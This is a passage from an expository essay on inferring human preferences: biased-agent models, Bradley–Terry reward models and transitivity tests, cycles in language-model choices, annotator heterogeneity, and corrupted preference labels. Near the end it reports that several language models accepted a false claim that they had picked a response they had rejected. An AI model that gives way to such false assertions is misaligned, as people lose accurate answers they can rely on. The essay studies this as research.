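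A model with such an error may still make accurate predictions. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys boring work would predict 99% of their actions correctly.

### Learning the mistakes from data

Researchers can also try to infer biases and preferences together. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models people who may have false beliefs and may discount hyperbolically. Some are naive and don't foresee that they will give in to temptation, while others are sophisticated and plan around it. In the paper's example, someone sets off for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest route, passes a donut shop on the way and eats there instead. Under the model, either this person's choices are very noisy, or the person is naive and prefers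 the cafe, but not strongly enough to resist donuts at close range.

The preference the model infers can differ from the person's most frequent choice. In one set of three trips, a person chose donuts twice and the cafe once, and the model gave a probability of 0.59 that they preferred the cafe. This probability rose when Evans and colleagues assumed that very noisy choices were less likely. A version of the model without time inconsistency implied a preference for donuts and treated the trip to the cafe as noise.

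Separating preferences from mistakes in this way required assumptions as well as data. Evans and colleagues chose the list of possible biases and assigned the same prior probability to every combination of utilities, beliefs and biases within set limits. Every planner on the list tends to choose what looks best to the person at the time. This excluded anti-rational explanations, in which the planner tries to get the worst result, from the start.

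Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to infer what people want without assuming in advance which biases they have. Their example is a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still finishes late. The student probably underestimated the work, but a researcher who assumed hyperbolic discounting might infer that they enjoy writing through the night. Shah and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to act as the planner and learn whatever biases the data contained.

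They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar environments. This was not enough, because a person who minimizes the negative of their reward also plans the same way everywhere. They then tried two further assumptions. One was that the researcher knows what the person wants in some of the tasks and can learn the planner from those. The other was that the person is close to optimal, which they built in by first training the network to imitate an optimal planner.

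Shah and colleagues tested the methods on simulated people moving through small grid worlds with walls and rewards. There were twelve types of people, including myopic people, overconfident people and hyperbolic discounters, each with and without noise. To score an inferred reward function, the researchers computed the best policy for it and measured how much true reward that policy earned. They also checked how well each method predicted the simulated people's moves after the walls changed.

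| Method | Share of the possible reward, average of all types | Correct predictions for an optimal person |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the person is optimal | 67% | 61% |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 80% | 60% |
| Learn the planner, with some rewards known | 90% | 62% |
| Learn the planner, starting from an optimal one | 86% | 64% |
| Learn the planner, without either assumption | 3% | 72% |

The method without either assumption predicted best, and it predicted well even in grid worlds it had not been trained on, but it inferred almost nothing useful about what people wanted. A researcher who judged the methods only by their predictions would therefore have chosen the one with the worst account of people's values.

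The methods that used one of the assumptions did better on average than assuming optimality or Boltzmann rationality, but all of these comparisons used a neural network as the planner. When Shah and colleagues replaced the network with a nearly exact calculation of optimal behaviour, the result for optimal people rose from about 87% to 98%, but the result for people who were optimal apart from Boltzmann noise was less than 9%. They concluded that the benefit of learning biases was smaller than the loss from using an approximate planner. The tests also involved no real people, whose biases may differ from task to task.

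Outside a simulation, someone has to say what the person wants in the tasks with known rewards, which is sometimes easy. Rawat and Rust note that a researcher studying tennis can assign the server a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the server's beliefs, the researcher can then infer those beliefs from how the server plays. The inference would go wrong if the server were a parent trying to lose to a child.

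### Statements, regret and reflection

So far the evidence has consisted of choices. Someone trying to find out whether Nora really wants to save would also consider what she says and how she feels after she chooses. Suppose one friend thinks Nora wants to save but gives in to temptation, while another thinks she prefers spending and talks about saving because people approve of it. The two friends could reasonably make different predictions about her.

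| Evidence | She gives in to temptation | She wants approval |
|---|---|---|
| Stated goals | She writes the same thing in her private diary | She says it mainly in company |
| Later regret | She is sorry about purchases that nobody else knows of | She is sorry only when someone finds out |
| Reflection | She still wants to save after going through her budget carefully | She drops the goal |
| Other people's judgment | Those who know her well believe her | Those who know her well do not |

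On one view, this evidence tests the claim that Nora wants to save just as evidence would test any other claim about her. Veedrac defended this view in a comment on Armstrong's essay *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, arguing that if a person prefers a happy life to one of pure agony, that preference is a fact, and anyone who denies it is mistaken about the world. Veedrac compared a reward function to a temperature scale. A scale may assign higher or lower numbers to hotter things, but which things are hotter is not a matter of opinion.

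Armstrong takes the opposite view, that a person's preferences are an interpretation others adopt for a purpose, not a fact about the person. He builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, in which people predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. According to Armstrong, humans interpret one another in similar ways because they share the same machinery for empathy, and this makes the interpretation feel like an observation. An AI system without that machinery could predict people perfectly and still conclude that they are fully rational, and Armstrong says that conclusion would not be wrong.

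Veedrac is right that feelings are facts. If Nora is miserable every time she checks her bank balance, a theory that implies she isn't is false. But she may also be delighted every time she buys something. A researcher can infer that she wants to save only by treating the misery as a better guide to what she wants than the delight. Interpreting the four rows of the table requires similar assumptions, for example that people are more honest in diaries than in company.

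Such rules are not always obvious. A commenter on Armstrong's essay on preference uncertainty considers a person who drinks a lot of coffee and might prefer to drink less. An AI system could infer that drinking the coffee is a mistake. By similar reasoning, it could infer that people make a mistake by not taking heroin, since they would want it after trying it. Most people would say that the earlier judgment is what counts. That seems right, but the person's behaviour before and after the first dose does not show it.

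*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) makes the difficulty more precise with two situations that have the same formal structure, in which a person's preferences can change in the same ways. Researchers could plausibly infer the same rewards in both, but the paper's authors have opposite intuitions in the two cases about which preferences an AI system should serve. They acknowledge that one could reply that the model left out whatever explains the different intuitions, but someone would still have to decide what to add to it.

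Reflection can also give unstable answers. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, who asked people about choices between gambles that conflict with expected utility theory. People disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Other research found that the order of questions can affect what people say about their values. If Nora endorsed saving after one sequence of arguments and spending after another, there would be no single answer to what she wants on reflection. A researcher could check whether this happens, so the assumption that reflection reveals her values is partly testable.

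Agreement between observers is weaker evidence than it looks. In an experiment with 120 people, Evans and colleagues showed one group two trips that suggested a person preferred the cafe, followed by the walk that ended at the donut shop. The group gave its highest rating to the explanation that the person had given in to temptation, which the model also supports. This shows that the model's inferences about behaviour are similar to people's. But if people share the same normative assumptions, as Armstrong and Mindermann think they must, they would agree whether or not those assumptions were correct.

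Evidence about how a person reaches a decision could help show what they want when their actions do not. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong poker hand, but Bob's confident betting suggests he may have a stronger one. Alice stays in. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that he probably has the better hand. These opposite aims lead to the same action. If researchers could see that her decision relied on a calculation about the cards, they would have good reason to think she wanted the money. They would first have to know which processes in her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob.

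Both sides of the dispute are therefore partly right. Once a researcher has decided what regret or reflection shows, evidence can refute a claim about Nora's values, but the researcher can't make that decision from the evidence alone. She can protect the test by deciding before she looks at the evidence. If she decided afterwards, she could keep any claim by dismissing inconvenient statements as insincere and inconvenient feelings as mistakes.

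### Why preferences may be the wrong thing to infer

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that separating preferences from mistakes would still not reveal a person's values. A preference only ranks one option above another, without showing how or why it is better. People construct their preferences from reasons and from richer concepts such as honesty, health and beauty, which both describe a thing and evaluate it. Nora might want to save because she values independence, or because she is afraid of losing her job.

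Nora's reason for saving affects how she would respond if her parents offered her money. If she values independence, she should be reluctant to accept it, but if she is afraid of losing her job, she might gladly accept. A record of her choices between saving and spending would not distinguish these reasons, so a model fitted to it might predict her response wrongly.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also reject the assumption that people can always weigh their values against one another. They describe someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may not prefer either option, yet may not find them equally good. Experiments suggest that some people have such gaps in their preferences. No utility function can represent a gap, because it assigns each option a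 number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

An error term can hide this failure. If the two lives had equal utility, a $100 bonus for moving should settle the choice, whereas someone with a gap would probably remain torn. A defender of the utility function can reply that $100 is small compared with the errors people make in such a decision. A researcher could test this reply by assuming that errors are the same size in different choices and that the bonus adds the same utility in each. The bonus should then change the odds by the same factor in the decision to emigrate as in a choice between two similar jobs. If it has a large effect on the choice of job and none on the decision to emigrate, the utility function and the two assumptions cannot all be right.

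Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing the single utility function with a three-stage model. A person first evaluates the options by each of their values separately, then combines those evaluations as far as they can, and finally decides. This is closer to how people describe hard choices, but it gives the researcher more parts to adjust. The researcher could explain a surprising choice by adding another value or by changing how the person combines the evaluations.

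The model could still be testable if the values had a fixed meaning. Saying that Nora values independence implies something about her parents' money only if "independence" means roughly the same thing in both situations. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that choices alone are enough to learn such concepts from, and suggest taking approximate meanings from language models, which learn from large amounts of human writing. A researcher who did this before looking at Nora's choices would have less freedom to reinterpret the concept when a prediction failed.

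## What reward models trained on human comparisons rule out

A researcher has much less freedom to fit the data with a reward model than with a general planner, because the Bradley–Terry model allows only the scores to vary. Whether people's choices can refute that model depends on how many responses to each prompt they compare, and how often.

### One restriction for each new triangle

Suppose people compare only two responses to a prompt, A and B, and prefer A 70% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model sets the difference in scores equal to the logarithm of the odds, so it fits if A's score is ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 higher than B's. For any frequency strictly between 0 and 100%, there is a difference in scores that matches it. So if scores can be set independently for each prompt, a dataset with two responses per prompt cannot refute the model, however many prompts it contains. In practice, one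 neural network scores the responses to every prompt and can't give them arbitrary scores, so a reward model may predict new comparisons badly. But those errors could come from the network even if the Bradley–Terry rule is right.

A third response adds a restriction, as in the earlier example with three options. Since differences in score add up, the odds multiply:

$$\frac{P(A \succ C)}{P(C \succ A)} = \frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} \cdot \frac{P(B \succ C)}{P(C \succ B)}.$$

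If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, then A must beat C with odds of 49 to 9, or 84.5% of the time. This holds whatever the scores measure. In some models, they measure regret instead of reward.

With 50 responses and one score fixed at zero, a Bradley–Terry model has 49 free scores to fit 1,225 pairwise probabilities, which leaves 1,176 restrictions. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) splits the log-odds of all the pairs into a part made of score differences and a cyclic part, which runs around triples of responses as in rock-paper-scissors. For 50 responses, the first part has 49 dimensions and the second has 1,176. The 1,176 restrictions require the second part to be zero.

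These restrictions concern probabilities, but a dataset that compares each pair once records only one choice per pair. A single cycle is therefore only weak evidence against Bradley–Terry, though pooling prompts can provide stronger evidence. By the odds formula, the cycle A over B over C over A is as probable as its reverse, so the earlier limit of one in eight applies to each. Suppose the same three AI systems answer thousands of prompts, and people independently compare each pair of answers once. If clearly more than a quarter of the prompts produced cycles, or if one direction were clearly more common than the other, no scores could make Bradley–Terry fit. A dataset with only one pair per prompt can't be tested even this way.

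Training produces scores whether or not the restrictions hold. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that training finds the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to the true ones, giving more weight to pairs that people compared more often. Suppose response A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 70% of the time. If people compare all three pairs equally often, training gives the three responses equal scores. If nobody compares A with C, training ranks A first and C last, and predicts that A beats C 84.5% of the time, though the true figure is 30%. Leaving out a different pair puts a different response first.

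A developer can also guarantee a good fit through the way they collect the data. Pukdee and colleagues show that Bradley–Terry holds exactly whenever the winning and losing responses to a prompt are statistically independent. A developer could meet this condition without asking anyone, by drawing every winner from a strong AI system and every loser from a weak one. Bradley–Terry would fit the data perfectly, but the fit would be no evidence about what people prefer.

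### Conditions that whole families of models share

A failure of the odds formula refutes Bradley–Terry but not other models that give each option a single value. Researchers use weaker conditions to test whole families of models at once. $P_{AB}$ denotes the probability of choosing A over B.

- Weak stochastic transitivity: if $P_{AB}$ and $P_{BC}$ are at least 1/2, then $P_{AC}$ is at least 1/2.
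- Strong stochastic transitivity: under the same conditions, $P_{AC}$ is at least as large as the larger of $P_{AB}$ and $P_{BC}$.
- The triangle inequality: $P_{AB} + P_{BC} - P_{AC} \le 1$.

The triangle inequality holds for mixtures of rankings, in which a person draws a ranking at random for each choice and follows it without error. Suppose the ranking puts A above B in 90% of draws and B above C in 90%. Both must then hold in at least 80% of draws, and in all of those A is above C.

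| Condition | What a violation refutes | Required $P_{AC}$ if $P_{AB} = P_{BC} = 70\%$ | Required $P_{AC}$ if $P_{AB} = P_{BC} = 90\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry odds formula | Bradley–Terry | Exactly 84.5% | Exactly 98.8% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | Fixed values with independent, identically distributed errors | At least 70% | At least 90% |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | Any single ranking whose higher option wins at least half the time | At least 50% | At least 50% |
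| Triangle inequality | Any mixture of rankings | At least 40% | At least 80% |

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* that data can satisfy weak stochastic transitivity without fitting a mixture of rankings, and vice versa. With up to five options, the triangle inequalities capture everything a mixture of rankings implies about choices between pairs, but with more options it implies further conditions.

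### Tversky's gambles

In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky reported that some people's choices violated weak stochastic transitivity. His five gambles ran from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00. Neighbouring gambles had nearly the same chance of winning, so people might ignore that difference and take the larger prize. The difference in chances between the first and last gambles was easy to see, so the same people might take the safer one there, completing a cycle. Each participant was offered each of the ten pairs 20 times, with other choices in between. Tversky counted a participant as preferring whichever gamble in a pair they chose more often.

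Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that a cycle of majorities does not show that anyone has cyclic preferences. They imagine a student who meets his adviser three times a week and offers her a choice of two places each time. She picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two thirds of the time. She always picks the place nearer to where she has just taught, and she teaches in a different building each day. Every choice follows a ranking by distance, but the ranking changes from day to day.

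Jim's friend Bob has an adviser who looks more consistent. He picks the first place over the second 90% of the time, the second over the third 90% of the time, and the first over the third 70% of the time. These figures satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, but no teaching schedule could produce them, because any mixture of rankings that matches the first two figures must put the first place over the third at least 80% of the time.

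Regenwetter and colleagues tested the triangle inequalities on Tversky's data and on data from more than 20 other studies of people and animals. Violations were about as common as expected from a 5% false alarm rate, even though researchers had designed some of the choices to provoke cycles. The mixture model is not especially lenient. With three options, two thirds of all possible sets of choice frequencies satisfy the triangle inequalities, compared with three quarters for weak stochastic transitivity. A later study of brain injury, *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, used the same test on people who chose 15 times between each pair of five items. Their choices varied but were compatible with a mixture of rankings.

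However, data that pass the test could still come from cyclic preferences. A second adviser might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A on two thirds of days, and have the reverse preferences on the others. Her preferences are never transitive, yet her choice frequencies are exactly those of Jim's adviser. Jim could tell the two apart by offering all three pairs on the same day and checking whether the answers form a ranking, as only his own adviser's would.

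Counting cycles is a poor substitute for a model of how choices vary. In an example from Regenwetter and colleagues, reversing one pair in a ranking of 102 items creates one cycle if the items are two places apart, but 100 if they are the first and the last. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in a commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, objected for similar reasons to an index that other researchers had used to classify participants as intransitive.

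The dispute continues. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, review six replications of Tversky's task and note that early ones supported him, while later research raised doubts. They developed a model in which people compare gambles one feature at a time and add up the differences. It implies a ranking for some parameter values and a cycle for others, so neither outcome alone can refute it. To test the model, a researcher would have to estimate the parameters from choices between some pairs of gambles and use them to predict choices between other pairs.

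### Evidence that a ranking exists

These tests assume that choices are transitive and look for evidence against it, so a small dataset can pass because it contains too little evidence. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) instead starts from the hypothesis that weak stochastic transitivity fails, so a dataset passes only if it contains enough evidence to reject that hypothesis.

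For every set of three items, Toyoda's test measures how much less probable the data become if the true probabilities violate weak stochastic transitivity, in whichever direction fits better. This penalty is twice the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The test confirms transitivity at the 5% level only if the smallest penalty across all sets of three exceeds 4.23. Suppose that in 100 comparisons of each pair, A beats B 70 times and B beats C 70 times. The smallest penalty comes from treating A and C as truly tied, so A must beat C at least 61 times before the test confirms transitivity. If A beats C only 55 times, a conventional test finds no violation, but Toyoda's test doesn't confirm transitivity either.

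Adding items does not raise the test's worst-case rate of false confirmations, which stayed close to 5% in simulations with up to 15 items and 100 to 900 comparisons per pair. But the test requires the same number of independent comparisons for every pair, and most datasets for reward models compare a pair once or not at all. It also confirms only the weak condition. Data in which A beats B, B beats C and A beats C 70% of the time each would pass easily, although Bradley–Terry requires A to beat C 84.5% of the time given the first two rates.

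### Language models asked the same question many times

These tests are much easier to run on language models than on people, because researchers can ask a model the same question as often as they like. Song and colleagues gave 20 language models gambles from Tversky's experiment and a later one. They read the probability each model assigned to each answer, which removes sampling error, and found substantial transitivity violations in many of the models. Such results describe the models, not the people whose writing and ratings the models were trained on.

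A test based on the triangle inequality can miss such violations when a model's choices are too random. Song and colleagues varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a language model's output is, from 0.2 to 2.0. Suppose that at a temperature of 0.5 a model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with probability 90%. At 2.0, each probability falls to 63%. The model's most frequent choices still form a cycle, but the probabilities now satisfy the triangle inequality.

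Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven language models on four tasks. The models chose which of two US cities has more people, which of two isotopes has the longer half-life, which of two jokes is funnier, and which of two people should be sacrificed when a car runs out of control. The first two tasks are factual, and the last came from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment with human participants. Each task had 50 items. The researchers asked about every pair repeatedly, using four wordings, presenting the items in both orders and labelling them with random letters.

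They averaged how far each set of three items fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. They then fitted a single ordering in which an item's chance of beating another rises with the gap between their average win rates, and simulated 1,000 datasets from it. The real shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated ones for nearly every combination of language model and task. It remained larger when the wording and the order of presentation were fixed, so variation in these does not explain it. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, usually chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

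The shortfall varied a lot. The typical excess over the simulations was 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine, but only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, which is too small to matter much even if it is real. The simulations also only approximate the full range of models with a single ordering, so the smallest excesses are weak evidence.

The test rejects the joint assumption of a single ordering and independent, identically distributed errors, so uneven errors alone can produce a violation. Suppose a language model estimates the populations of cities A and B precisely but C's only roughly. The values are 2, 1 and 0, with a normal error of standard deviation 10 on C and almost none on the others. Then A beats B practically always, B beats C 54% of the time, and A beats C 58% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C nearly 100% of the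 time, so the test would count a large violation even though there is a single ordering. But uneven errors can't explain the cycle among the athlete, the executive and the old woman. If errors are independent and symmetric, the item with the higher value wins at least half the time, so majorities can't form a cycle.

### When several orderings explain an anomaly

Chawla and colleagues replaced the single ordering with a mixture of up to five. For each comparison, the model draws one ordering at random and follows Bradley–Terry with that ordering's scores, except that a certain share of comparisons are coin flips. They fitted the mixture to four fifths of the pairs and used it to predict the rest. In most cases it predicted at least as well as a single ordering. The gains were largest for half-lives and the Moral Machine, and small or absent for jokes and city populations.

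The mixture could have failed this test because five orderings of 50 items have only 254 adjustable numbers (245 free scores, five rates of coin flipping and four free weights) to fit 1,225 probabilities. With only three items, two orderings have more adjustable numbers than there are probabilities. But a mixture of any number of orderings must satisfy the triangle inequality, so choices like those of Bob's adviser would refute it.

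But any mixture of orderings is also equivalent to a single set of values with correlated errors. Each item's value is its average score across the orderings, and the error is the difference between that average and its score in the ordering drawn. The two descriptions imply the same choice frequencies, and Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot distinguish them. Jim had better evidence because his adviser's timetable, which he could check without looking at her choices, predicted which ranking she would use on which day. No comparable evidence yet shows which ordering a language model is using, or that it is using one at all.

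Testing predictions on pairs left out of the fitting is a partial substitute, and by that standard the mixture explains some of the anomalies better than others. On half-lives and the Moral Machine, the extra orderings usually improved these predictions. On city populations, the fit used the equivalent of two to five orderings for four of the seven language models, but predictions improved little or not at all, so the extra orderings seem mostly to accommodate the anomaly without explaining it. In other cases the mixture neither accommodated nor explained the anomaly. For OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, the fit used only one ordering, although the shortfall from strong stochastic transitivity was among the largest in the study. For DeepSeek-R1 14B on the Moral Machine, it used the equivalent of 4.9 orderings out of a maximum of five, and in simulations the method became less accurate at five.

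The factual tasks also show that a language model's answers can fit several orderings without reflecting several sets of values. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States, but the mixture fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers ranks it 3rd in two orderings and 41st in the one with the most weight. Chawla and colleagues interpret this as confusion about particular items, but they interpret the orderings in the moral task as distinct systems of value. They used the same statistical model for both, so the difference in interpretation comes from what they know about the tasks.

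Under Popper's rule, a researcher may add orderings if they lead to new predictions that could fail. For example, if an ordering lasts for a whole conversation, the first few answers should predict the later ones better than the overall frequencies do. If a prompt changes only how often each ordering is used, the scores within each ordering should stay the same. But a researcher who adds another ordering after every failed prediction can explain any result, just as Popper's Adlerian could explain any behavior by feelings of inferiority.

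Chawla and colleagues also fitted the mixture to human answers from the Moral Machine. The answers come from many people, so different orderings are less surprising. The largest component, with 59% of the weight, gives priority to children and pregnant women, and the second, with 26%, gives priority to law-abiding or high-status people. The cross-validation covered only the language models, so the evidence for these human components is weaker.

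### What models with cycles still exclude

Another way to handle intransitive choices is to let the reward model represent cycles. The general preference model gives each response a list of numbers instead of one score. In its simplest form, each response is a point on a circle, and the log-odds that one response beats another equal the sine of the angle from the first to the second. Three responses spaced evenly around the circle then form a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors, with each beating the next 70% of the time.

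This version can't represent a fourth response that beats all three responses in the cycle. All three would have to lie within the half-turn ahead of it, but the responses in a cycle are spread around the whole circle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that longer lists of numbers can represent such a winner in some cases, but that any fixed length fails for some cycles. They therefore add an ordinary score to the cyclic part, so that a response with a high enough score can beat everything else.

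With one circle and 50 responses, the combined model has at most 49 free scores and 100 coordinates to fit 1,225 probabilities, so it still places at least 1,076 restrictions on them. It also requires the probability that A beats B to be the same whichever response appears first on the screen. But if the cyclic part has all 1,176 dimensions, the model fits any frequencies strictly between 0 and 100%. Okahara and colleagues allow all these dimensions but use a prior that pulls the cyclic part towards zero, which makes cycles less probable without ruling any out.

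Huang and colleagues report that their combined model consistently outperformed both Bradley–Terry and the general preference model on RewardBench 2, a test of how well reward models judge responses. With the small language model Gemma-2B-it as the base, the improvement was 1.23%. This is only indirect evidence that people's preferences are cyclic, because the combined model did particularly well on questions with several equally good answers, which involve no cycle.

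### Annotators of unknown types

Pooling comparisons can also hide differences between annotators. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) proves that if each annotator compares only one pair, even data from infinitely many annotators does not reveal how preferences are distributed among them. Suppose half of the annotators like long responses and the other half dislike them equally strongly. Every response then wins 50% of its comparisons, as it would if no annotator cared about length.

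Asking each annotator to choose among three responses can solve this problem. Suppose the responses are short, medium and long, and each step up in length raises the score by 2 for half of the annotators and lowers it by 2 for the others. Only 12% will choose the medium response, compared with 33% if nobody cared about length. Chidambaram and colleagues apply a theorem from econometrics which implies that, under mild conditions, one such choice from each of many people determines the whole distribution of preferences.

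Pairwise comparisons can be enough if the researcher assumes more about the types. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, consider two types, each of which follows Bradley–Terry with its own scores. They prove that comparisons among five or more items determine the scores and the size of each type, apart from a set of exceptions with measure zero. One exception is two equally large groups with opposite tastes. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) distinguishes this generic identifiability from strict identifiability, which allows no exceptions. The two-type model is also falsifiable with five items, because they give ten probabilities and the model has only nine free numbers. Four items give six probabilities for seven free numbers, so the types can't be identified.

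If researchers ignore annotator types, they may misjudge even the average reward. Suppose 70% of annotators score A 1 higher than B, and 30% score B 5 higher than A. A wins 51% of the comparisons, although B's average score is 0.8 higher. The results would look the same if every annotator scored A 0.05 higher than B. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that anonymous comparisons cannot reveal the average reward in general, and that standard training favours responses with a higher Borda count, the average share of comparisons they win.

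If two responses each win half the time, the annotators may be divided into two firm camps, may all be wavering, or may have no preference and be choosing only because the form requires an answer. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices cannot distinguish these cases, even if every annotator answers sincerely. Researchers can tell firm camps from the other two cases by asking the same annotators again, because members of a camp give the same answer twice. They can find out how many annotators have no preference by offering an option to abstain.

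Asking annotators the same question more than once can also refute the model that Saravanan and colleagues use. In that model, the rate at which two annotators disagree, minus the rate at which one annotator contradicts an earlier answer, equals half the variance of the annotators' stable preferences. A variance can't be negative, so the model would be false if annotators contradicted themselves more often than they disagreed with one another, whatever types of annotator the researcher assumed.

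## Whether annotators' answers are preferences

When people's comparisons contradict a reward model's choice rule, a developer can keep the rule and blame the answers. Reward modeling treats each recorded comparison as a report of a stable preference. Researchers can test this auxiliary hypothesis separately. An annotator with a stable preference should usually pick the same response a week later, with the two responses in the opposite order, or under a different wording of the question. If annotators don't, a failed prediction may be only weak evidence against the choice rule.

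### Annotators who defend the response they rejected

In a choice-blindness experiment, a person makes a choice and the experimenter then presents the rejected option as the one they picked. In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues did this with photographs of faces, and participants objected to only 13% of the swaps. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) applied the method to the kind of comparison that developers collect to train reward models. Fifty paid participants each read 20 pairs of AI responses from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, and picked the better response in each. They then had to justify half of their choices on a new page, which showed one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." For four of each person's choices, the page showed the response they had rejected.

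Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected, and 39 of the 50 people never objected. One participant had picked an explanation of how the planet Venus came to be linked with Lucifer. The page then showed the other response, which calls Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The swap came after the choice, so a developer would have recorded the participant's original answer. The result therefore doesn't mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong. Participants who didn't object to the swap may also still have had a preference. In 69 of the 200 cases, the participant raised no objection but gave reasons that fitted the response they had originally picked. In 42 cases the reasons fitted the swapped response, and in 71 they were too vague to match to either.

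Other experiments suggest that many people notice a swap and keep quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, found that people's pupils widened after the photographs they had chosen were swapped, whether or not they reported the swap. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, tested whether the original preference survived. Their 32 participants objected to 17% of swaps between faces. Later that day, participants still rated the face they had picked as more attractive than the one they had rejected, but by only 0.38 standard deviations on swapped trials, compared with 0.68 on trials where they had only made a choice. About two weeks later, the gaps were 0.55 and 0.54, so the swap had weakened the preference temporarily but not replaced it.

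Choice blindness is therefore weak evidence that annotators lack preferences, but better evidence that a developer can't verify a label by asking the annotator to explain it.

Replacing the annotators with language models would not remove the problem. Wu told fifteen models that they had picked the response they had rejected. Nine accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. Some of the nine were relying on their own earlier explanations. When Wu left DeepSeek-R1's explanation out of the conversation, its acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

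### How a reward model can absorb bad labels

Random labeling errors can greatly distort a reward model's scores before they show up as poor accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the preferred response the higher score. Suppose people prefer A to B 90% of the time, and 10% of the labels are flipped at random. A then wins 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry gap in scores falls from 2.20 to 1.52. A still scores higher, so the model still gets this pair right. With unlimited data, it would keep ranking A above B as long as fewer than half the labels were flipped.

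Wu tested this on real data by flipping between 0 and 50% of the 160,800 training labels in HH-RLHF and leaving the test labels unchanged. The reward margin, the average gap in score between the preferred and the rejected response, fell by half when 16.3% of the training labels were flipped for DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and when 32.6% were flipped for Gemma-2-2B (2 billion). The table shows the arithmetic for the 90% pair next to Wu's results for DeBERTa.

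| Labels flipped | Ideal score gap for a 90% preference | Fall in DeBERTa's accuracy | How often a comparison with a clean model detects the corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.52 | 0.9 points | 64% |
| 20% | 1.05 | 2.5 points | 100% |
| 30% | 0.66 | 4.5 points | 100% |
| 50% | 0 | 17.4 points | 100% |

At 10% corruption, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, but the corrupted model disagreed with the clean model on about 11% of test pairs. About 6% of pairs must therefore have gone from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. McNemar's test, in the last column, compares these two groups. A second test, which compares several models trained on each dataset, detected every level of corruption. But both tests need a model trained on clean labels or several training runs, and a developer with one dataset of unknown quality usually has neither.

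The reward model's own scores can also be misleading. Wu had a language model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, selected the response that each corrupted reward model scored highest, and scored those selections with the clean reward model. At 50% corruption, the selected responses scored no better than random ones. The corrupted model's own top score still rose with the number of candidates, because the highest of 64 numbers tends to exceed the highest of 4 even if the numbers are meaningless. The clean model is itself an imperfect measure of real quality, since its accuracy was only about 67%.

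Other experiments differ on how clearly a fall in accuracy reveals wrong labels. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing half the training labels with random ones, which makes about a quarter of them wrong, lowered the score on the benchmark RewardBench only from 0.843 to 0.757. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) reports that accuracy fell sharply for every standard method as more labels were flipped. Its language models were trained directly on the preferences, without a separate reward model. The effect also depends on which labels are wrong. When Wu flipped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the reward signal almost disappeared, but flipping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Real annotators are probably also least reliable on close pairs.

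### Four kinds of unstable answer

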